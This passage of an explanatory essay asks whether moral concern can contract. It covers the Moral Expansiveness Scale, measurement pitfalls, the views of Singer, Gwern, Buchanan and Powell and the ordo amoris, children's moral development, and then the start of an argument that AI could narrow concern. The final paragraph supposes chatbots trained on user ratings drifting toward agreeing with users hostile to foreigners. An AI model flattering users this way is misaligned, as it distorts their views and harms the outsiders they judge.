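# Whether moral concern can contract, and whether optimization or AI persuasion could narrow it

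## What moral concern is and what counts as its contraction

Moral concern means treating a being's interests as mattering for their own sake. Someone who objects to starving a dog because it would suffer has moral concern for the dog. If they object only because the dog belongs to a neighbor, their concern is for the neighbor. People show moral concern in their judgments, feelings and conduct. They have the most for family and friends, less for strangers, and usually even less for animals and plants.

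The *moral circle* is the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral concern, with more weight near the center. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in a 1981 book on the widening of concern from family and tribe toward all humanity and beyond. *Contraction* is a fall over time in the range of beings who receive moral concern, or in the weight that people give to those far from the center. People usually suspect war, scarcity and propaganda as causes. A newer worry is that AI systems could cause contraction in whole populations, by selecting whatever content keeps people clicking or by persuading them in conversation. Checking such a claim requires first deciding what a contraction would look like.

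Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *When development constricts our moral circle* that philosophers and psychologists have no agreed definition of "concern". In their review of research on children, they define it as a sense of obligation to help or protect others, and they use the sinking of the Titanic in 1912 to show how much this leaves out. Women and children had priority in the lifeboats at a time when American women still lacked a national right to vote and child labor laws had little force. So a society's concern for a group might fall in one respect, such as fair treatment, and hold steady in another, such as rescue.

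### Breadth, depth and a scale for both

Singer's circle divides beings into those inside it and those outside. Some early psychological studies took the image literally and had participants circle the entities they included or cross out the ones they excluded. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, objected that concern comes in degrees. They distinguished *breadth*, which is how many kinds of beings receive any concern, from *depth*, which is how much each receives. Two people may both count refugees as inside the circle, while one would house a refugee family and the other would only sign a petition. A list of who is in and who is out would not show this difference, or a whole population's shift from the first attitude to the second.

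Crimston and colleagues built the Moral Expansiveness Scale to capture both dimensions. Respondents sort 30 entities, three from each of ten categories, into four bands. They place an entity in the inner circle (3 points) if they think it deserves the "highest level of moral concern and standing" and feel responsible for its treatment. The outer circle (2 points) means moderate concern and a much weaker sense of obligation, and the fringes (1 point) mean minimal concern and no obligation. Entities go outside the boundary (0 points) if respondents think concern for them would be "extreme or nonsensical". Totals run from 0 to 90. The first sample, 117 American adults, averaged 44.21.

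The table gives the full list, with average ratings from a later American sample. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) recruited that sample while testing a ten-item version in *Moral expansiveness short form*.

| Category | Entities | Average rating (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner or spouse | 2.90 |
| Ingroup | fellow citizen, neighbor, co-worker | 2.06 |
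| Revered people | charity or aid worker, national leader, soldier | 1.90 |
| Marginalized people | person with an intellectual disability, LGBT+ person, refugee | 1.79 |
| Outgroup | person of different religious beliefs, supporter of the opposing party, foreign citizen | 1.54 |
| Environment | old-growth forest, coral reef, national park | 1.36 |
| High-sentience animals | dolphin, chimpanzee, cow | 1.30 |
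| Low-sentience animals | fish, chicken, bee | 1.16 |
| Plants | apple tree, rose bush, redwood | 1.05 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.46 |

Here and below, an outgroup is a set of people whom someone sees as belonging to a group other than their own. In the last row, murderers rank below apple trees, so distance from the self only partly determines where a being ranks. People also rank others lower for what they have done or are believed to have done.

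People who score higher on the scale are more willing to make sacrifices for others, though the evidence comes mostly from hypothetical choices. In the original studies, higher scorers said they would be readier to donate a kidney to people outside their family and to give part of an imagined inheritance to animal and environmental charities. In another scenario, a dictator threatened to wipe out various groups, and participants stated how many members would have to be at risk before they would die in the group's place. Higher scorers named lower numbers, even after Crimston and colleagues controlled for seventeen other measures, including empathy and moral identity. In the later sample, the full scale's correlations with such choices ranged from .24 to .34, so scores explained at most about 12 percent of the variation.

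The best test of real conduct involved 89 psychology students in Australia, who could write a letter, for no extra credit, supporting legal personhood for a captive chimpanzee named Tommy. Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of writing by about 6 percent. The sample was small and the only cause tested concerned an animal, so the study provides little evidence of how well a score would predict the treatment of foreigners.

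The bands have a weakness too, because each one combines what an entity deserves with how responsible the respondent personally feels for it. Suppose a man comes to believe that governments should look after refugees but that private citizens need not. He might move "refugee" from the inner circle to the outer one while still thinking that refugees matter as much as before.

### Dropping out, weighing less, becoming fair game

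Concern for a group can shrink in three ways, and each resembles a case in which conduct changes but concern does not. A coastal country that rescues refugees from the sea can illustrate the difference.

Its citizens might stop seeing the drownings as a moral matter. Refugees would then have dropped out of the circle and fallen to 0 on the scale. Rescues would also stop in a country whose navy had run out of seaworthy ships, but people there would still grieve over the news, blame the government and restart the patrols when they could.

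The citizens might instead still believe it is wrong to let refugees drown but be willing to give up much less to prevent it. Refugees would still have some moral standing, but their weight would fall from 3 to 2 or from 2 to 1. A recession that halves every budget, including the one for rescue, can look similar because absolute spending drops, but the weight of refugees against other claims stays the same.

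The last possibility is that people come to see harming refugees as permissible for a time. During an emergency, citizens who would say in general that refugees matter as much as anyone may accept that border guards shoot at boats. This case is the hardest to classify, since people often override the interests of those they care about. Someone can kill an attacker in self-defense, as a last resort and with regret, without losing any concern for the attacker. A permission to harm counts as contraction when people accept reasons for the harm that they would once have thought too weak. Concern has not contracted if guards fire under orders that they think wrong, or if a population always thought the harm acceptable and has only now acquired the guns.

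In every version, conduct alone is weak evidence of concern. Marshall and colleagues make the same point with the example of a person who cares about climate change but doesn't buy solar panels, because they are expensive or because none of the neighbors has them. It helps to see how people act once the constraint is gone, and whether they still feel guilt or assign blame while it remains. A law or a habit can also go on protecting a group for years after most people have stopped caring about that group.

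### Factory farming as the hard case

Over the twentieth century, producers in rich countries moved chickens and pigs from open ground into crowded sheds and raised far more of them. This was a contraction of moral concern only if people had cared more about these animals before. If most people in 1920 already saw a hen as just a source of eggs, they had little concern to lose, and the change was in technology and the price of meat. Judged by conduct alone, however, the shift would be one of the largest contractions on record.

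We can't give the scale to people in 1920, but present-day ratings of farm animals are low. Cows belong to a category that averages 1.30 out of 3, and chickens to one that averages 1.16. Both averages are close to the fringes, the band for entities that have minimal moral standing and toward which people feel no duty. People who give these ratings could start keeping hens in cages without changing any of their moral views.

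One reply is that conduct can itself reduce concern. People care about animals and also eat them, which is called the "meat paradox", and one way to ease the discomfort is to decide that the animal doesn't have much of a mind. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, by Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, reports a repetition of a 2012 experiment in which participants credited an animal with fewer mental capacities after learning that it would become food. The effect size (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.30 in the repetition and 0.40 in the original. Beliefs about minds matter here because people give more concern to beings that they think can feel pain, pleasure or fear, according to *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018). An industry that supplies cheap meat to more people therefore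 gives more of them a motive to believe that animals have less of a mind. However, the effect is small, and an experiment that lasts minutes cannot show that it accumulated over decades.

Factory farming probably began without a contraction of moral concern and may have caused a modest one afterward. Either way, the amount of harm a society does is a poor measure of how much its moral concern has changed.

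In studies that Marshall and colleagues review, American children aged five to nine mostly chose to rescue two dogs over one person, while adults chose the person even when a hundred dogs would die. Children were also less likely than adults to class farm animals as food. If these differences come from growing up, nearly everyone's moral concern for animals contracts between childhood and adulthood. The society's concern does not contract, though, if each generation goes through the same change at the same age. Finding a contraction in a population therefore requires comparing adults at one date with adults at another.

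### Less for everyone, or less for outsiders

Concern can fall generally or selectively. In the table, fellow citizens, neighbors and co-workers average 2.06 and the outgroup averages 1.54, a gap of 0.52. If both averages fall by 0.30 over ten years, the gap stays the same and people have become more indifferent to everyone. If only the outgroup's average falls by 0.30, the gap grows to 0.82 and people favor their own group more. The outgroup loses the same amount of concern in both cases, and both count as contraction because people far from the center matter less than before. But the causes are likely to differ. Exhaustion or general distrust could produce the general decline, while hostility between groups would produce the selective one.

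Some of the field's vocabulary covers only the second pattern. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer et al., 2019) defines parochialism as moral regard for socially closer and more tightly knit groups *relative to* more distant and looser ones, and universalism as the reverse. Someone whose regard for everyone faded at the same rate would not become more parochial by this definition.

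The choice of task matters for the same reason. Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, measured the moral concern of 899 people in two ways. When participants rated each kind of being with no fixed total, those who cared more about distant beings did not care less about close ones. When they divided a fixed pool, which Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports was 100 "moral concern points", giving more to some beings necessarily left less for others. People across the political spectrum still put family and friends first.

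A fixed pool of points can mislead anyone looking for change over time. Suppose a woman has 60 units of concern for her family and 40 for outsiders, and she divides 100 points in the same proportion. If both amounts halve, she still splits the points 60 to 40, so the decline doesn't show. If her concern for her family instead grows to 90 while her concern for outsiders stays at 40, outsiders drop to 31 points, and she seems to care less about them even though her concern hasn't changed. Free ratings avoid both errors, but they let a person rate everyone highly without choosing between them. The points are also hypothetical, so neither task shows what people would do with real money.

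Free ratings have their own problem, because adding them up can hide a contraction. Suppose a person rates all three outgroup entities at 2 and all three plants at 0. Some years later, the same person rates the foreigner, the believer in another religion, the supporter of the other party, the apple tree, the rose bush and the redwood all at 1. Three kinds of people have dropped from moderate concern to minimal concern, which carries no obligation, but the total is unchanged. The number of entities that receive any concern has risen by three, which would look like moral progress.

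Lopsided moral circles of this sort are common. *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021) reports three studies with 985 participants, more than a third of whom valued nature above human outgroups. Their total moral concern was the same as that of participants with the opposite preference. They were also more inclined to see minds in animals and less inclined to see them in outgroup members, which is a form of dehumanization. People with the same total concern can therefore differ greatly in how they regard strangers. Because the studies compared people at one moment, they do not show that anyone's concern has moved from people to nature.

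Moral concern can vary with several kinds of distance, such as species and time, so moral circles can differ in shape as well as size. In *Moral circles*, MichaelA (2020) imagines one person who cares about all animals alive today but hardly at all about the future, and another who cares about humans in every century but about no animals. Neither circle is larger. Claims about contraction should therefore keep the categories separate and specify toward whom concern has fallen.

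### How wording moves the answers

Small changes in the questions can shift the answers a good deal, even in a careful breakdown by category. In *Expanding the moral circle*, Laham (2009) ran three studies in which some participants decided which entities to include in their moral circle and others decided which to exclude. The two tasks are logically equivalent, since anything not excluded is included, but the participants who were excluding ended up with larger circles. A plausible explanation is that people leave doubtful cases where the instructions first put them, which is inside the circle when the task is to exclude and outside it when the task is to include.

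A few minutes later, participants who had been told to exclude items from the list also rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment than other participants did. Laham found that the size of the moral circle they had just drawn statistically accounted for the difference.

Crimston and colleagues describe two similar results in their review. In a 2013 study, also by Laham, people who had to think of 3 examples of beings in the moral circle then reported larger circles than people who had to think of 15. Three examples come easily, and people seem to take that ease as a sign that there are many more. People also show wider concern when they compare animals with humans than when they compare humans with animals.

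The Moral Expansiveness Scale has no include-or-exclude step, so Laham's main effect may not carry over to it directly, but its scores are unstable in other ways. When 307 people took the ten-item version twice, five weeks apart, their two scores correlated at only .61, and Crimston and colleagues suggest that answers may depend partly on context. Group averages also differed between two samples in the 2016 paper, of 117 and 119 people, that came from the same online labor marketplace. One averaged 44.21 and the other 54.13, a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. If those averages had come from two surveys ten years apart, with the higher one first, they would have looked like a large contraction in moral concern.

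## Four views of how moral concern changes

The Moral Expansiveness Scale dates only from 2016, so people studying how moral concern has changed over centuries have to rely on laws, customs, religious practice and records of violence. They have interpreted this evidence in four ways. Some think that concern widens over the long run and that reversals are temporary. Others think it moves from one set of beings to another, with no known net direction. A third view is that wide concern lasts only as long as people feel safe. The fourth is mainly a view about values. It holds that a narrower, ordered concern can be right, and so some contractions should not be regretted.

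### Reason as an escalator

The best-known argument for long-run widening comes from Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*. Singer starts from the biological observation that social animals, including early humans, help their kin and those who return favors. According to Singer, humans then became able to ask each other for reasons. If a woman takes nuts that others in her tribe have gathered but lets nobody take hers, they can ask why the two cases differ. She can't just answer that she gains from one and loses from the other, because she needs a reason that the whole group could accept, such as that the best fighters deserve more nuts. She may favor that rule only because she fights well, but it commits her to taking fewer nuts once her skills decline.

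For most of history, the group that had to accept such reasons was small. Biblical law let Israelites own foreigners as permanent slaves but forbade them to treat fellow Israelites that way. A Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC honors Pythion of Megara for killing seven men and for bringing sorrow "to no one among all men who dwell on earth", so its writer evidently didn't count the seven. Plato later proposed that Greeks at war stop enslaving other Greeks and razing their houses, but he let them keep doing both to non-Greeks.

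Singer thinks that people who reason will find it hard to stop at concern for their own society. Someone who no longer justifies actions to neighbors by saying "it benefits me" cannot consistently justify them to foreigners by saying "it benefits my society." The same reasoning extends to other animals, because a pain is no less bad when a mouse feels it. Singer concludes that moral concern should eventually cover all beings that can feel pleasure or pain. He compares reasoning to an escalator because people who start may not foresee where it will take them. The people who first cut notches in a stick to keep count had no idea that this would lead to square roots and calculus.

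This view allows for reversals. Singer writes that each advance becomes the starting point for later generations unless "countervailing forces" crush it. One advance in French inheritance law was reversed and then restored within thirty years. The state used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died owning land in France. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Napoleonic Code soon restricted the new right to citizens of countries that offered the same to the French, and in 1819 France dropped the restriction.

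Much of the pressure comes from public argument. Singer quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who in a 1944 study of race in the United States described how people in a dispute keep appealing to values that cover all human beings, because every group shares them. Racist attitudes then come into the open, and the people who hold them have to reconcile them with the principles they profess. Myrdal thought mobility, education and communication sped this up. In a 2010 preface, Singer asks how the internet will affect this process but leaves the question open.

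Singer admits that the account of early ethics is partly speculation. The account also has trouble with rules that everyone can follow, such as "each society should put its own members first", because nobody who adopts that rule is making a special exception for themselves. Singer answers the parallel rule for individuals, that everyone should pursue their own interests, with a dilemma. If people defend the rule because it works out best for all, they already accept that everyone's interests count equally. If they defend it as simply true, whatever its consequences, they must explain where such truths come from. Someone who believes that God ranks our duties will think they can explain this. Singer had also become more open to objective truth in ethics by the 2011 edition, which makes the second half of the dilemma harder to press.

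The psychologist Steven Pinker assembled the fullest historical record for this view in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He reports that homicide rates in European countries fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and that governments abolished slavery and judicial torture in the same period. He proposes five causes for this decline in violence: states that monopolize force; trade, which makes other people more valuable alive than dead; the growing influence of women; wider contact through travel and reading; and Singer's escalator of reason. He does not regard the decline as smooth or guaranteed.

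If Pinker is right, reason is one of several causes, and the others could reverse, since states can collapse and trade can stop. The record is also mostly of behavior rather than concern. A homicide rate can fall because courts and police improve, even if nobody cares more about strangers. The abolition of slavery is better evidence of a change in concern, because abolitionists argued openly from the interests of the enslaved, and many had nothing to gain.

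### Gods, graves and mousetraps

The essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, argues that histories of expanding moral concern leave out the losses. People call it progress when the circle grows, but when it shrinks they say that the excluded beings never existed or never mattered, so they don't notice a loss. Gwern also finds it odd, if reasoning widens concern, that philosophers as able as Plato and Aristotle had so little effect and that most of the widening happened in the past five centuries or so.

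Some of the losses may only be changes in factual belief. Gwern quotes the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who said that people no longer execute witches because they no longer think there are any, and that a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes the house has no mice has not become humane. The same reasoning applies to losses of concern. If people today would care about a being as much as their ancestors did once they shared their ancestors' beliefs about it, then only the belief has changed.

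Gwern's largest example of shrinking moral concern is the gods. In one ancient story, the god Pan stopped a messenger on the road to complain that the messenger's city was neglecting his sacrifices, and the city's assembly listened respectfully and made amends. An atheist who ignores Pan has changed a belief about what exists, so moral concern hasn't contracted. Gwern points out that most people are not atheists, yet they seldom let a god's wishes stop a profitable building project. But Gwern explains this by saying that most modern believers don't act as though their religion's claims were facts, which is again a matter of belief. It is also doubtful that the Greeks were showing moral concern. Their gods punished offenses with madness and the ruin of whole families, which was reason enough to sacrifice to Pan without caring about him for his own sake.

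Sacred animals lost their protection when people stopped believing in the gods. But people who had spared a snake because of a god may have had no concern for the snake itself.

The dead are a harder case to explain away. William of Wykeham, a medieval bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and provided for ten chaplains. Gwern quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a later fellow of the college, as saying that one chaplain is left and Wykeham gets two prayers a year. Fellows who don't believe in purgatory disagree with him about a fact, but a judge who sets aside a bequest knows that the dead person existed and what they wanted done with the money. English common law forbids most trusts that would run forever, and heirs and lawyers have broken up others. By contrast, Greek and Roman households held land near the family tombs partly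 on behalf of the dead.

People seem to give the dead less moral weight than they once did, and part of this decline doesn't depend on any belief about an afterlife. Part of it may still depend on whether people believe that things can go well or badly for someone after death, because those who think they can't will see no interest left to protect.

Infants receive more moral concern than they did in antiquity. Rome's Twelve Tables, an early law code, required fathers to kill deformed newborn sons, and Greek cities let parents abandon unwanted babies. Historians disagree about how often this happened. Gwern cites one estimate that Athenians may have killed or abandoned as many as 20 percent of newborn girls, and another historian's objection that anything above a few percent is demographically impossible. Concern for fetuses has risen and fallen. Early Christians banned infanticide but seem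 to have tolerated some abortion, the Catholic Church came to oppose all of it, and many countries now permit it. Lewis's test doesn't settle this case, because two people can agree on every fact of embryology and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a child. The change therefore isn't only one of factual belief, and people will see a large contraction or none depending on whether they think a fetus has that standing.

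There is no doubt that prisoners exist and suffer. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008, and notes that television comedies and police dramas treat prison rape as a joke or a useful threat. These examples show little concern for prisoners, but not clearly less than in earlier states, which flogged and hanged people in public. Gwern's history of judicial torture looks more like a cycle. Parts of northern Europe used little torture before Roman rule, more under it, little afterward, and more again when rising states revived Roman law, before finally giving it up.

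Moral concern for the last group, descendants, may not have shrunk. Gwern cites low birth rates, public debt and resource depletion as signs that it has, but concedes that the evidence is shaky in either direction. People can have fewer children because they want to give each one more. Economists' practice of discounting is a better sign of low concern. It shrinks a future harm by a fixed percentage for every year of delay, so at 5 percent a year, a million dollars of damage a century from now counts for about $7,600 today. But many economists justify the rate by expecting later generations to be richer, and no older practice clearly gave the future more weight.

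Lewis's test makes Gwern's list much shorter. Moral concern has probably shrunk for the dead and may have shrunk for fetuses, but it mostly hasn't for gods and sacred animals. This is enough to show that the circle has not grown in every direction, but not that losses cancel gains, and there is no agreed way to weigh the neglected dead against the freed slaves. The test also removes some entries from the list of gains. The end of witch trials no longer counts, and Gwern doubts that the rarity of American treason executions does either. The United States has friendly neighbors, two oceans and an enormous military, so a traitor can rarely endanger it. When nuclear war seemed a real danger, it executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage.

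### Wide concern as something people can afford

The treason example suggests that people are generous when generosity requires little sacrifice, and would be as harsh as their ancestors if they faced the same danger. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell develop this idea into a theory in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*.

Buchanan and Powell compare human morality to the armor of water fleas. As the chapter *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Inclusivist Moral Progress* explains, some species grow spines and helmets only if the water in which they develop carries chemical traces of predators. Armor slows a flea down and takes energy to build, so a flea that grows it only when needed does better than one that always or never does. Biologists call such a trait *adaptively plastic*. Buchanan and Powell think that people similarly have a capacity to shut outsiders out and a capacity to include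 them, and that their surroundings determine which one develops.

For early humans, strangers could be dangerous because they might attack, compete for food and water, or bring diseases to which the group had no resistance. Where people detect signs of these dangers, Buchanan and Powell expect distrust of outsiders and strict loyalty to the group. Where states keep the peace, food is plentiful and medicine controls infection, excluding outsiders brings fewer benefits and still has drawbacks, such as lost trade and allies. Buchanan and Powell call wide concern a luxury good, meaning that people take it up once their safety and basic needs are secure.

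Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution made tribalism a conditional response, so people can broaden moral concern by changing the conditions. Their theory is more hopeful than the common argument that broad concern will never last because evolution made people tribal. The same reasoning implies that gains can be lost. The chapter *Naturalizing Moral Regression* predicts that concern will narrow if the old conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have. The second possibility matters most for a rich and peaceful country, where a politician who persuades people that immigrants carry disease can set off the response with no disease present. Buchanan and Powell discuss this as demagogic manipulation, and they describe the trend toward inclusion as neither inevitable nor perhaps even probable.

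This view predicts that moral concern depends more on how secure people feel than on how much time has passed, so a frightened generation can have narrower concern than its grandparents did. Fear should matter even when the danger is imaginary. Groups that people associate with the danger should lose the most concern, while concern for beings that pose no threat, such as whales, could stay the same. Concern should recover when people feel safe again, and good arguments, however many, should not be able to substitute for safety.

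The water flea analogy doesn't settle when moral concern would change. Fleas respond to the water in which they develop. If people do the same, a frightening decade would narrow the moral concern of those who were children during it, and surveys of adults might not show the effect for twenty years. If adults respond as well, concern could narrow within months of a scare and recover just as quickly. Someone looking for a contraction would need to know which pattern to expect.

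The theory also supports much of the pessimists' case, because it predicts that people will fail to treat outsiders decently during wars, famines and epidemics, when decent treatment is most needed. It could become hard to disprove, too, if any narrowing of concern counts as proof that people felt threatened. A fair test therefore has to measure the sense of threat separately from the hostility.

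### When nearer people come first

Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, accepts several of Gwern's examples of contraction but argues that some were improvements. People can extend concern to things that have no welfare, and a society that gives less weight to sacred objects, ancestors or the nation may be better for it. Ruiz calls Singer's position a "moral cylinder", because comparable interests count equally wherever they occur, and contrasts it with a "moral cone", in which everyone may count but weight declines with distance. Ruiz adds that weight can be negative, since people have sometimes treated the destruction of enemy soldiers as good in itself. The Moral Expansiveness Scale stops at 0, so it cannot record a change from indifference to ill will.

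Christian thinkers have long defended the cone under the name *ordo amoris*, or "order of love". *Ordo amoris and our obligation to love*, in The Williams Record, traces the idea to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. Augustine wrote that people should love everyone equally but, since nobody can help everyone, should first help those whom time and place have brought closest. Aquinas ranked the duties of love in more detail, but held that a stranger in extreme need can come before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent.

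The idea made the news in January 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance used it to defend the Trump administration's immigration restrictions. According to National Catholic Reporter's *JD Vance vs. the Vatican*, Vance, who converted to Catholicism in 2019, said that people love their family first, then their neighbor, their community and their fellow citizens, and after that "you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". Religion News Service's *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025) reported that Vance accused Democrats of putting migrants' needs ahead of citizens' needs.

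One can defend such an order without theology. Parents who let their own child go hungry to feed two strangers would fail in a duty that is specifically theirs. In experiments that Marshall and colleagues review, American adults tend to blame people who help a stranger instead of a relative, although they praise help to strangers when no relative loses by it. Assigning duties to particular people also helps ensure that someone does them. If every child had an equal claim on every adult, no particular adult would have to get up at night for any particular child. People also know more about what their neighbors need, and governments are accountable to their own citizens in a way that they aren't to other countries' citizens.

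Pope Francis replied in a letter to the American bishops dated February 10, 2025. In a passage quoted by Contending Modernities, a University of Notre Dame website, he denied that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests" that reaches other people little by little. The true order of love, he wrote, comes from meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler stops to help an injured man whom others have passed by. The pope rejected the image of concentric circles, which Vance and Singer both rely on, rather than only asking Catholics to widen their circle. He described a person as related to everyone, especially the poorest, from the start.

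The dispute depends partly on what "after that" means. If near duties must be finished before distant ones begin, the rest of the world gets nothing, because the needs of a family and a country never run out. If nearness only adds weight, a large enough need far away can still outweigh a small one at home, as Aquinas's exception implies. The second reading is hard to object to, and most people probably follow it. On that reading, concern can contract if people come to give distant needs less weight, even if the ranking stays the same.

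Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, raise a different worry about very wide circles of moral concern. Suppose that the concern we owe a being is proportional to how much pleasure and pain it can feel, and that an insect can feel at least a millionth as much as a human. Neither assumption is outlandish. Since there are about 10 quintillion insects, together they would matter as much as 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. Humanity's first duty might then be to protect the well-being of insects. They make a parallel argument about AI. If beings that deliberate consciously as well as humans do deserve at least equal rights, and AI systems soon deliberate that way, many of them could have claims that conflict with human interests and outweigh them.

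Doubt about whether insects feel anything doesn't remove the problem. In a blog post, Schwitzgebel (2025) considers a fictional fly bred for bliss and gives it only a 0.1 percent chance of being conscious. If conscious, each fly enjoys a millionth of a human lifetime's pleasure, and the resources that sustain one person can produce a hundred million flies a day. Over a human lifetime of 100,000 days, the flies come out ahead by 10,000 to 1. (The post gives the figure as a thousand, which is a slip in the multiplication.)

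Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong challenge recent books that call for more concern for animals and AI systems but recommend only moderate changes. In *The Moral Circle*, for example, Jeff Sebo looks for policies that benefit both humans and other beings, and allows humans to give themselves some priority while they are still learning how to help others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo's principles justify such moderate changes. They agree that certain widely held principles would demote humanity, but one is tempted to accept the demotion, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

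The second response treats putting humans last as a sign of an earlier mistake in the reasoning, which gives defenders of an ordered concern an argument. The most likely mistake is adding up interests. Singer settles conflicts by adding up everyone's preferences, weighted by strength, and any method that adds will eventually let enough tiny interests outweigh a large one. People could keep insects inside the circle of moral concern and still deny that ten million of them ever count for as much as one person. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out a danger in ranking by mental sophistication instead. Humans who claim priority over ants on that ground would have to yield to a more sophisticated AI, and it seems self-serving to give the highest rank to exactly the level of sophistication that humans happen to have.

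### Children who start out wide

Marshall and colleagues review studies that often found wider moral concern in younger children than in older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if concern widened as reasoning developed. In one study, children aged five to ten in five countries heard stories about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood by, and said whether the bystander had to help. The youngest children in every country thought that everyone had to help, including strangers, but older children's answers differed by country.

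| Country | Older children's judgments about friends and strangers, compared with younger children's |
|---|---|
| Germany, United States | Friends and strangers no longer have to help; only parents do |
| India, Japan | Friends and strangers generally still have to help |
| Uganda | Older children are more likely to say that friends and strangers have to help |

The researchers found a similar result for physical distance, which they tested only in the United States. Younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say that a bystander had to help, whether near or far. They talked about how bad the situation was, for instance that the person might have a broken leg. Older children were more likely to say that people can choose what to do. American children's readiness to save dogs over a person extended to pigs when the choice was between ten pigs and one person. Later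 studies found similar results in Poland and Spain.

These results raise two problems for the argument from reason. First, Singer's account begins with creatures who help their kin and partners and learn through reasoning to extend their concern further. Children who think a stranger is as obliged to help as a parent don't start with that narrow concern. Second, children in all five countries get better at reasoning as they grow up, but between the ages of five and ten their judgments narrowed in two countries, held roughly steady in two and widened in one. Culture explains that pattern better than reasoning ability does. The older American children had even learned to see individual freedom as a reason for narrowing.

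Much of Singer's position still holds even though children's moral concern narrows in every generation, because the position is about what societies come to accept over many generations of argument. Singer also describes a middle stage in which people follow their society's customs before some begin to question them. The narrowing between the ages of five and ten could be children's entry into that stage. The claim that equal consideration is the only rational basis for ethics doesn't depend on how anybody develops, since a conclusion can be correct even if five-year-olds reach it for poor reasons.

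The children's reasons may have been poor. Marshall and colleagues suggest that younger children don't yet grasp that helping requires giving something up and that helping one person can mean not helping another. The studies of strangers and distance asked children only what someone ought to do, and the children had nothing to give up. When children have to part with something of their own, some evidence shows the opposite pattern, with older children giving more stickers to strangers and sacrificing more to correct unfairness toward others. Marshall and colleagues consider the evidence on behavior too mixed for a firm conclusion.

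The findings from the five countries also fit poorly with the security view. Uganda is by far the poorest of the five, and it is where obligations to strangers grew with age. One study of children's judgments can't refute Buchanan and Powell, especially since their theory concerns outsiders who seem dangerous and a hungry child in a story does not seem dangerous. But it suggests that poverty alone need not narrow people's moral concern.

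### What would tell the views apart

Part of the disagreement is about values, and surveys can't settle whether Vance or Francis has the right order of love. The rest depends on facts that people can investigate.

The most useful evidence would come from what happens after moral concern contracts. War is the obvious source, since it can turn neighbors into enemies within weeks. If Singer is right, concern should recover and eventually pass its old level, because the arguments for it remain. If Buchanan and Powell are right, it should recover only as far as people feel safe, and should stay narrow in a country where people remain afraid, however freely they debate. If Gwern is right, recovery follows no general rule, and some groups, such as the dead, may never regain the concern they lost.

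Another question is whether hardship itself narrows concern or whether people must also believe that outsiders are to blame for it. Shortages and rumors of shortages often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate in historical cases, but experiments can vary them separately. If belief alone is enough, whoever controls what people hear about outsiders could narrow a whole population's concern even in a peaceful and prosperous society.

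Singer's view depends on arguments changing people's moral concern even when their circumstances stay the same. On Buchanan and Powell's view, arguments could do this for people who already feel secure but should have little effect on people who don't. A test would give the same arguments to secure and frightened people and measure their concern again weeks later, using questions that don't repeat the arguments' wording.

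Finally, concern for people close by may or may not come at the expense of everyone else. Law, Bae and colleagues found no such trade-off when people's ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, but money, time and places in a refugee program are limited. If people can love their own more without caring less about strangers, a politics that puts citizens first need not narrow moral concern. Whether it does in practice depends on how its leaders talk about noncitizens.

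## The argument that AI could narrow moral concern, and the main objections

AI systems, like politicians, can influence how people regard outsiders. They now rank the posts people see on social media and answer questions that people once took to friends, teachers or priests. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, the philosopher William MacAskill said that people already ask AI how they should act, and turn to it for political information and therapy.

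OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, grew from more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to about 1.2 billion in December (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), or roughly one in seven people alive. The app for Google's chatbot, Gemini, passed 1 billion monthly users in August (Google, 2026, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*), after gaining 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with generated text, also had more than a billion monthly users by July (Free Press Journal, *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*).

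These figures show that a change to a single model can alter the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive. They can't be added together, because many people use more than one of the products. They also don't distinguish someone who wanted a recipe from someone who asked whether their town should take in refugees.

### Side effect, deliberate use and built-in values

AI could unintentionally narrow moral concern through *engagement optimization*, which means choosing or generating content to maximize clicks, shares, replies or time spent. Suppose a social media feed can show either of two posts about a hostel for asylum seekers. One reports that a resident robbed a shop, and the other that residents have started a football team. If the robbery gets more comments, the feed shows it to more people, and over a year people in a town may read about dozens of robberies and nothing about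 football teams. Something similar could happen with chatbots, because companies train them partly on users' ratings of their answers. If users who complain about foreigners give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will push the chatbot toward agreeing.

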